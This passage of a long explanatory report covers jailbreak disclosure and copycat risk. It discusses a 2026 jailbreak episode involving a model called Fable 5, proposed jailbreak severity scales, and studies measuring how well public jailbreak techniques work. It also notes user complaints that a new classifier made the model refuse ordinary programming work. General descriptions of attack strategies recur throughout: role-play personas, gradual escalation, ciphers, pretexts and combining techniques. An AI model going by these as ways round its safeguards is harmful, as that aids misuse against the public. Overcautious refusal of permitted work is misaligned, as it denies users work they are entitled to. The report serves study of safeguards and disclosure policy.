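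Partial fixes give finders a reason to withhold prompts even after a company has responded. Federico Pierucci, one of the poetry researchers, told DW that people could rewrite a harmful request in countless ways that might not trigger a model's safeguards. A filter trained on the poems in the dataset could miss others. As with the 2023 code, a company could receive all the finders' examples and still have an incomplete defence.

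*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) acknowledged that its analysis might make attacks easier, so it released no reusable set of attack prompts and gave sensitive details only where the science needed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty agreements to allow similar partial disclosure. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed.

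Such a rule would suit the encryption attack, and Adversa AI roughly followed it. But eight of the nine companies did not answer the Italian researchers' private warning about the poetry technique. After that, the researchers could have kept the technique from copycats only by publishing nothing.

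## The Fable 5 jailbreak reports of June 2026 and the severity scales that followed

In June 2026, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released that week. About a day later, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for all customers worldwide. The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator had also publicly claimed to have broken the model, but Anthropic only disputed his claim. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and the Frontier Model Forum published a similar one in November. Both scales rate a jailbreak as more serious if attackers can easily obtain it.

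### From release to suspension in four days

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A jailbreak that fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given the public access to abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

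Most public information about 11 and 12 June comes from unnamed officials and company sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The exact time of the government's order comes from Anthropic.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Within days | Pliny claims a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputes |
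| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its report |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
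| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the government had never before used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

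Pliny's claim had a much quieter reception. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said were the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. When a classifier blocks a sensitive request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which may explain some of the confusion over which model had replied.

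Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous content. This review was the closest thing to a check for copycats in the episode, but it covered only the first days after launch. Anthropic did not say how many people had tried Pliny's method or how it had searched for them.

### How Amazon's report reached the government and Anthropic

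Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It called officials on the Thursday evening, two days after the release. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. CNAS said that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model. Neither Axios nor CNAS names those companies or describes what they found, so it is hard to tell whether they had reproduced Amazon's technique or discovered others.

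The accounts do not establish when Amazon's report reached Anthropic, whether Amazon sent it directly, or whether it did so before calling the government. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. By the next day, it had also shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist who now runs Luta Security.

The order of events affects what the case can show about advance warning. If Amazon told Anthropic before it told the authorities, even by a few hours, it gave the developer a chance to act first. If Anthropic first heard from officials, the warning bypassed the only company that could fix the model. A dated public record like CERT/CC's would have shown who was told first.

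Officials and Anthropic also describe the Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that set a deadline but gave no details of the threat. Anthropic said publicly that evening that the government's letter also lacked specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials may have demanded a withdrawal without explaining the technical case for it.

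### What Amazon's researchers got the model to do

Anthropic played down the jailbreak in its 12 June statement. It said the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. That is more worrying because such code gives an attacker a start on a working attack.

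Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because any vulnerability that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is an easy one, and a jailbreak tried only on easy cases might or might not work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed none of the abilities unique to the Mythos model.

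Anthropic described the jailbreak as a borderline case for its safeguards, but the categories it published in early July only partly support that description. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as low-risk when other models can also find them, and often allows it. It classes developing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. The exploit demonstration therefore looks like something the safeguards were supposed to stop, even if weaker models could also write the exploit.

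### The government's reasons and outside opinion

RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that Amazon's findings had raised White House concern about China gaining access to the powerful model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they were not at Mythos's level. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem.

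Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access, but had dismissed it as isolated. By this account, a quick fix would have avoided the order.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly answers these concerns, because it covers what one technique got out of Fable 5 in a few cases, while officials were worried about what a better technique might get. Finding one bypass within days of release is some reason to expect others, especially if several companies had each found one. But Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, so a rule requiring a model to be withdrawn over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. A source close to the company also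 told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected.

Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day, and that models need to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers. Her experience makes her opinion useful, but Anthropic chose her to read the report. Two weeks after the suspension, CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

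Others thought Anthropic's problem went beyond one narrow jailbreak. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall also credited Anthropic with progress, since 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on the model before it. A count of working jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each could do, so Hall's figures are compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

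### What the repair changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the centre also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its post.

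The classifier detects the request and sends it to Opus 4.8, but as Tom's Hardware pointed out, Fable 5 still has the ability to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, blocking the request on Fable 5 may not have made this information much harder to get. The classifier could still be worthwhile if the technique would have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.8.

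The drawback is that programmers' ordinary work now triggers the classifier more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already complained before the suspension that the model was too restrictive. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example, in which Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 during a search for research on jailbreaks.

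The repair satisfied the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

Anthropic also opened a bug bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised to share the new safeguards for independent testing and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks,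 so officials should hear about the next serious one from Anthropic as well as from its competitors.

### Why the private report had larger consequences

Amazon's report led to a worldwide suspension of almost three weeks, while Pliny's public posts drew a denial. A jailbreak clearly didn't need publicity to have major consequences. It mattered more that Amazon could reach senior officials directly and that they took its findings seriously, particularly when other companies were calling too.

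The public posts may still have added to the alarm. Hall attributes the suspension to a single "viral" jailbreak that drew regulators' attention. Axios and Anthropic give more detailed accounts, and both trace the suspension to Amazon's report. But an official who had seen Pliny's screenshots that week might have found Amazon's claims easier to believe. In July, Pliny reportedly said he was holding back another jailbreak.

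The suspension also protected Fable 5 against copycats. In a normal embargo, the finder keeps the technique secret while the product stays online. Anthropic instead described the technique in its statement of 12 June, but the model was about to go offline, and it returned with a classifier trained to block the technique. Readers of the news coverage therefore had almost no chance to try the technique on the unrepaired model. Few developers would choose this protection, though, since by Anthropic's description the order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

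None of these accounts links Amazon's technique to a real attack. In its first statement, Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5, even a narrow one, that had led to a harmful result. The episode is therefore better evidence of how governments and companies react to jailbreak reports than of how criminals do.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which left governments without a threshold for action. It outlined a scale on 30 June and published an early draft a few days later. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

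The scale scores capability gain and discoverability, along with two other things:

- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows the technique.

A jailbreak gets the top capability gain score, 4, if its output matches that of a human expert or greatly speeds up experts' work, and would have severe consequences if misused. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The rater can then raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

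A public or very easily found technique gets the full discoverability score. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level for techniques that testers could find with ordinary effort. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The scale therefore directly rewards pre-disclosure, because reporting a technique in confidence keeps its score down.

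These draft rules conflict when a technique is simple but confidential. Its confidentiality points to a score of zero, while its simplicity could justify the full score, so the rater has to decide how long it is likely to stay secret. Many-shot jailbreaking was one such technique in early 2024, when Anthropic had privately warned other developers but expected people to discover it independently before long.

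In Anthropic's examples of how the scale works, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4. According to Mitchell, a harmless example of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, would be CJS-0.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because any scanner can detect the flaw. The model would be doing the same thing, but the score compares it with the tools available at the time, and those have improved.

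A rater who accepted Anthropic's tests would presumably score Amazon's jailbreak CJS-0 without considering how easy it was to find. A government official who thought the technique could unlock more of the Mythos model's abilities would score it higher. The scale would have made this disagreement easier to describe in June, but someone would still have had to settle it. Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should run any such scale, because outsiders will doubt ratings that companies give to jailbreaks of their own models.

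### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the agreement for sharing jailbreaks, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reported that the framework is meant to give companies a common way to measure the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware says the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then.

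The framework has the same four parts as Anthropic's scale, under slightly different names. The rater scores each part from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope appear to measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The rater then combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical.

| What the scale rates | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
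|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score for expert-level help with severe consequences | Top score if the jailbroken model performs much like one without safeguards |
| Range of uses | Zero if the technique works on one vulnerability | Top score if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of use | Rises as users need less skill and effort | Top score if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
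| Ease of discovery | Zero for a hard-to-find or confidential technique | Zero if finding it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Normal policies and security ratings apply |

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's differ most clearly in how they treat confidentiality. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's zero for discovery depends on what an attacker would need to find the technique, and a trusted reporter's silence is not among the reasons for a zero. If that is right, the Forum's scale gives less credit for pre-disclosure, but its scores don't rely on a secret technique staying secret. A technique that is easy to find but known to only one researcher could score zero on Anthropic's scale and higher on the Forum's.

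The Forum also says that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that a company should ignore it. Tom's Hardware called the two documents "strikingly similar" and noted that Anthropic was a founding member of the Forum, but it had no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version.

### Scoring one jailbreak before and after publication

Suppose a researcher finds a technique that makes a model discover serious flaws that other tools miss in one common type of software. Finding the technique took months of specialist work and a lot of computing, and using it takes some skill. The researcher first reports it in confidence and later publishes it. The scores below are invented, and they assume that Anthropic's three levels of discoverability are worth 0, 1 and 2 points.

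| | Anthropic, before | Anthropic, after | Forum, before | Forum, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth or scope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **4** | **7** |

Publication adds 2 points on Anthropic's scale and 3 on the Forum's. These points raise the final rating only if they move the total past a cut-off. On the Forum's scale, capability gain also limits how high or low the rating can go, so a total of 7 does not determine the rating by itself.

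The result also depends on what the researcher publishes. A general description of the technique would affect only the discovery score. A script that runs the whole attack could also raise the score for ease of use, because readers would need less skill. If the researcher instead keeps the technique private and publishes the software flaws, scanners will soon detect them. The capability gain from finding those flaws will then fall towards zero, as with Log4Shell, although the technique may still reveal others.

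Anthropic's levels imply something about how much publication increases risk. Suppose that each level is *r* times as serious as the one below, that moving up a level takes *k* points, and that publication adds *d* points. If seriousness rises smoothly with points, publication multiplies it by

$$r^{d/k}$$

With invented values of *r* = 4, *k* = 2 and *d* = 2, publication makes the jailbreak four times as serious. The multiplier is the same for any jailbreak that goes from the lowest discoverability score to the highest, as long as the capability gain is above zero. In practice, the effect of publication could vary a great deal. Publishing a one-line prompt might bring in thousands of new users, but an outline of a method that needs special equipment might bring in none.

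### Whether the scales rest on evidence about publicity

Anthropic's draft cites no measurement of how much publication increases misuse. The company says it based the draft on its own experience of preventing misuse, with feedback from partners and the government. The Tom's Hardware account of the Forum's framework doesn't mention one either. Attackers are presumably more likely to use a technique they can look up, but the number of points given for discoverability is a judgement.

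Publication can also help defenders, but neither scale appears to lower a jailbreak's score for that. The prompts in JailbreakHub, for instance, gave OpenAI plenty of text to learn from. A jailbreak that circulates only on a private Discord server would get a lower discoverability score, yet the developer might take much longer to notice and block it. Because Anthropic's rule forbids lowering the calculated level, evidence that a jailbreak was rarely copied could not reduce its rating.

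Both scales handle displacement better, because they compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do. If an attacker could get equally good help elsewhere, the capability gain is zero and publicity makes no difference to the rating. But this could miss some copycat misuse. Under Anthropic's draft, the rating depends partly on whether the output is useful to experts and not only to novices, but many people who copy a famous prompt are likely to be novices. A prompt that helped thousands of them carry out ordinary attacks might score low, even if most would never have found the alternatives. Mitchell says the framework also counts a large reduction in the expertise, time or money an attack needs, so a rater might score such a prompt higher.

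Ratings of ordinary software flaws have had a similar problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research that found prioritising by severity alone to be no better than picking flaws at random, because severity doesn't show which ones attackers will use. A newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, uses data on attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of a different project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, but the criticism applies to both jailbreak scales.

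Developers could collect similar data on jailbreaks from their stored conversations. They could compare misuse before and after publication for a few dozen jailbreaks to see whether publication usually quadruples misuse, increases it by much less, or increases it only for prompts that anyone can paste. Raters could then base discoverability points on what people did with published techniques.

The scales may influence when researchers publish. If companies deal with the highest-rated jailbreaks first, they will get to a public technique before an equally capable one reported privately. A researcher whose private report has gone unanswered could get the technique a higher rating, and perhaps a faster response, by posting it online.

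## Tests of whether published jailbreaks still work

A published jailbreak can help a copycat only while it works on some model that person can use. By November 2023, most of the prompts in JailbreakHub had stopped working on GPT-3.5, although anyone could still find them. In 2026 FAR.AI and the technology company Cisco each tested much newer models and found that an attack's success depended heavily on the model, but neither measured how many people attempt such attacks.

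### FAR.AI's test of public techniques

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code, and jailbreakers' forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest strengthen an attack, disguise its text, or follow up on the model's first answer.

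The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 combinations that software picked at random and 500 that an experienced tester built by hand. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, and it advanced in a domain only if it succeeded on at least half. The next round used 24 new requests and the same threshold. The researchers then tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

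| Model | Universal, random (of 1,000) | Universal, hand-built (of 500) | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These totals include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. The researchers had tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier and also found no such combinations.

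Biology was the best-protected domain. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. The hand-built combinations also failed in biology on Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on Grok 4.3. These results are hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's statement in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every domain.

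The result for Fable 5 dates from the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had restored the model with its new classifier. This result and 0DIN's count of 11 jailbreaks that worked on the model's first day can both be right. Some of those jailbreaks may have been too narrow to meet FAR.AI's definition, or Anthropic may have blocked them by July.

### How far to trust the counts

An AI model judged each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. People who checked 600 answers agreed with the model on 89.0% of them. The model counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

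Those misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the errors fell evenly, a combination that truly worked on a share *p* of requests would appear to work on

$$0.764p + 0.023(1-p)$$

of them. For this to reach 0.75, *p* has to be about 0.98. Real errors probably cluster in borderline answers, so a combination may not need to be quite that good, but the totals of 448 and 249 are still more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the combinations share techniques, though, so 448 jailbreaks are far fewer than 448 separate weaknesses.

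The dollar figures are rougher. FAR.AI's announcement lists the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 as $24, the lowest of any domain. A table in the full report lists it as $206, the highest of the four domains in which random search succeeded. The lower figure is probably total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher figure accounts for near-duplicates and assumes that the attacker tests each combination on eight requests before paying for about a hundred more to confirm that it is reliable. Without the eight-request test, the cost would be $954.

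Every method the researchers tried ranked the models in the same order of difficulty. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are therefore useful for comparing models but don't show what a real criminal would pay.

The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations would work. That many is unlikely, because all 500 hand-built combinations failed, but a few working ones could easily exist.

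The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a live model's responses. Such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models. FAR.AI's zeros therefore show only that fixed combinations of common public techniques failed, and a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

### Pasting a prompt and combining techniques

FAR.AI mostly tested known techniques in new wording rather than prompts as people had posted them, because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The results are good evidence that publicly known techniques still work on some models, but they don't show whether someone could succeed by pasting an old forum post.

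The tester's skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of those the tester built by hand. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The tester knew which personas and disguises usually worked and left out the weak ones, while the random combinations included techniques that lowered the success rate. One person made all 500 of the hand-built combinations, so another expert might have done noticeably better or worse.

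A beginner who knows the techniques therefore still has to learn how to combine them. FAR.AI estimated that a person could find some of the techniques with about fifteen minutes of searching, but combining them is harder. An expert who published a finished combination would spare others that work. FAR.AI kept the working details out of its public report and gave the companies an unredacted version before publication.

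### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from five companies. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts. It also made 6,986 attacks across all the models in 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase after a refusal, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. The table shows six of the models.

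| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The single-prompt results better reflect what happens when someone pastes in one published prompt and gives up after a refusal. That person would usually fail on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Persistence helps a great deal on most models, but the user has to judge how to respond to each refusal without help from the published prompt. On all three Amazon models, however, single prompts worked better than conversations.

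A few prompts can also work very well even when the average success rate is low. On Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of 2,006 is 44 successes, and forum users don't choose prompts at random. If they share and vote for the ones that work, a copycat's chances could be much better than the average. Conley and Chang do not report whether any of their prompts were public, so their study doesn't measure how often published prompts succeed.

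Some of the general methods were public. Role-play, the idea behind DAN, was the most successful of the five conversation strategies, working 29.9% of the time across all models. Crescendo, which Microsoft had described two years earlier, was the least successful but still worked 20.0% of the time. Success rates varied much more between models than between strategies. Each strategy's success rate was at least 79 percentage points higher against the most vulnerable model than against the most resistant one.

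These figures don't measure how often ordinary attempts succeed. Cisco chose many prompts because they were difficult for models to resist, and it tested the models without the filters that companies add to finished products. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". The single prompts also worked best for hate speech and profanity, which are very different from FAR.AI's weapons requests.

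### Newer rankings

FAR.AI's ranking may already be out of date for Grok. In August, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, placed Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's. But an undated copy of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts the newer Grok 4.7 third, with a security score of 93.31. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 98.00, and Grok 4.3 had scored 16.25 in July.

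That is a very large improvement if it holds up. The entry is for "Grok 4.7 High", which presumably means a high reasoning setting. People using a different setting might have weaker protection, since Cisco found that turning reasoning off roughly doubled how often attack conversations succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast. F5 Labs' score also measures something different from FAR.AI's, so 93.31 can't be converted into a number of universal jailbreaks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models.

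### Experiments with novices

Automated tests can't show what an inexperienced person would do with a published jailbreak. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how people write jailbreaks by asking 92 participants to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated themselves as novices and half as experts, and half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. All participants could make as many attempts as they liked.

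Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and all of those requests failed. Twenty-one made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and failed again. But novices often succeeded once they invented a pretext. Everyone who presented the request as a way of keeping people safe got at least one detailed answer. The experts did better overall and were more likely to find several approaches that worked. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116).

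The researchers showed the participants no examples of jailbreaks, so that their prompts would be original. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a published prompt would have helped the novices. Nearly all the experts imitated known prompts, so their results suggest that published prompts help, but the experts also understood ChatGPT's restrictions better than the novices from the start.

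Results also depend on the model and the request. GPT-3.5 was much easier to fool than the best models of 2026, and a fake news story is a mild request compared with weapons instructions. A novice's improvised excuse would probably fail on a model that resisted 500 expert combinations. On models where improvising no longer works, published jailbreaks could therefore be more useful to novices than they were in 2024, provided that those jailbreaks still work.

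A direct test would randomly assign novices to get no help, a general description of a technique, or a ready-made prompt, and compare how often each group got a useful answer from a current model. If the true rates were 50% without help and 70% with the prompt (both figures are invented), each group would need about 90 people for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Answers that comply but do not help

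Some published success rates are too high to use as estimates of harm because they include useless answers. *Don't Listen To Me* tested 448 existing prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Annotators scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response, but the success rate counted any score above 0 as a success, even if the answer contained no information.

The researchers counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, arguing that failing to refuse already broke the model's rules. This is a reasonable way to study refusals, but a poor measure of how much help an attacker gets. If 100 attempts produce 50 refusals, 30 empty answers and 20 detailed ones, the measured success rate is 50%, but an attacker who needs details succeeds 20% of the time. Timm and colleagues used a much stricter standard, requiring specific harmful content, but did not check whether the instructions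 were correct.

To measure correctness, researchers can test a jailbroken model on questions with known answers and calculate how much of its accuracy it loses:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy without jailbreak} - \text{accuracy with jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without jailbreak}}$$

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported that jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy by up to 91% in tests that included mathematics problems. A jailbreak's success rate did not clearly predict the loss of accuracy, so the jailbreaks that got models to answer most often were not necessarily the most useful. In one experiment, only many-shot jailbreaking and one other method consistently kept the model useful. More capable models did not lose less accuracy than weaker ones.

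That last finding no longer holds for the newer Claude models. The 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues showed that the average loss of accuracy shrinks sharply as models improve. Role-play and similar attacks that don't encode the request generally reduce the accuracy of models above Haiku 4.5 by less than a tenth. Attacks that hide the request in a cipher reduce it more, because the model also has to decode the request.

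Jailbreaks still reduce performance on difficult tasks. Averaged across the models, the loss was 21.8% on science questions that need a lot of reasoning and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent carrying out a longer task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. A copied prompt may therefore be good enough for getting facts out of a strong model but work poorly for running a complicated project.

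Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. Someone who pastes a prompt once would probably get worse answers. Keeping the best of ten results may explain part of the difference from the 2025 study, as may the newer models and different jailbreaks. The 2026 tests covered only Anthropic's models, so they don't measure how accurate a jailbroken Grok or Gemini would be.

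### Moving to a less protected model

Because users can take a blocked technique to another company's model, it stays useful until the slowest developer has blocked it. If *n* developers take *t*₁ to *tₙ* weeks, its useful life is

$$\max(t_1,t_2,\ldots,t_n)$$

A published jailbreak can still be used for a year if one developer takes that long to fix it, even if two others fix it within three weeks. An earlier Cisco study also found large differences among openly released models. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, attacks in longer conversations succeeded 25.86% of the time on Google's model and 92.78% on Mistral's.

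Companies also differ in what their models will do without a sophisticated attack. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to write persuasive content on extreme topics such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini complied more often than in the previous round of tests.

An attacker who switches to a less protected model may have to accept a less capable one, but the difference can be small. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, a capability score within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8's. GLM-5.2's security score was 46.58, about half that of the best-protected model.

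A published jailbreak makes the most difference on a model that refuses a plain request but complies with one that uses a known technique. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved this way in July, at least for chemistry and explosives, where they refused almost every request made without a jailbreak.

A technique that works on one model may need changes to work on another. FAR.AI found that some techniques helped across both vulnerable models and all five domains, while others helped only in some cases. Someone copying a single prompt could easily give up after a few refusals. A more determined attacker can keep trying other models, though FAR.AI points out that repeated attempts also give security teams more chances to notice the attack.

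## What records of real misuse show about copying

Google and Anthropic publish investigations of hackers, spies and fraudsters who misused their models. The companies usually explain what the users wanted and how far they got, but rarely establish where a jailbreak came from. In the clearest example of copying, which Google reported in January 2025, government-backed hackers pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini, but Gemini refused to help.

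The table compares five cases. The two Gemini cases come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) and its November follow-up, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Anthropic described the espionage group GTG-1002 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and the last two cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft also publish threat reports, and adding their cases could lead to different conclusions.

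| Case | Source of the jailbreak | Did it work? | Reported harm | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed group on Gemini | Copied from public prompts | No | None | Paid attack services |
| China-linked group on Gemini | Cover story, origin not stated | Yes, after a refusal | Advice that could help an attack | Not stated |
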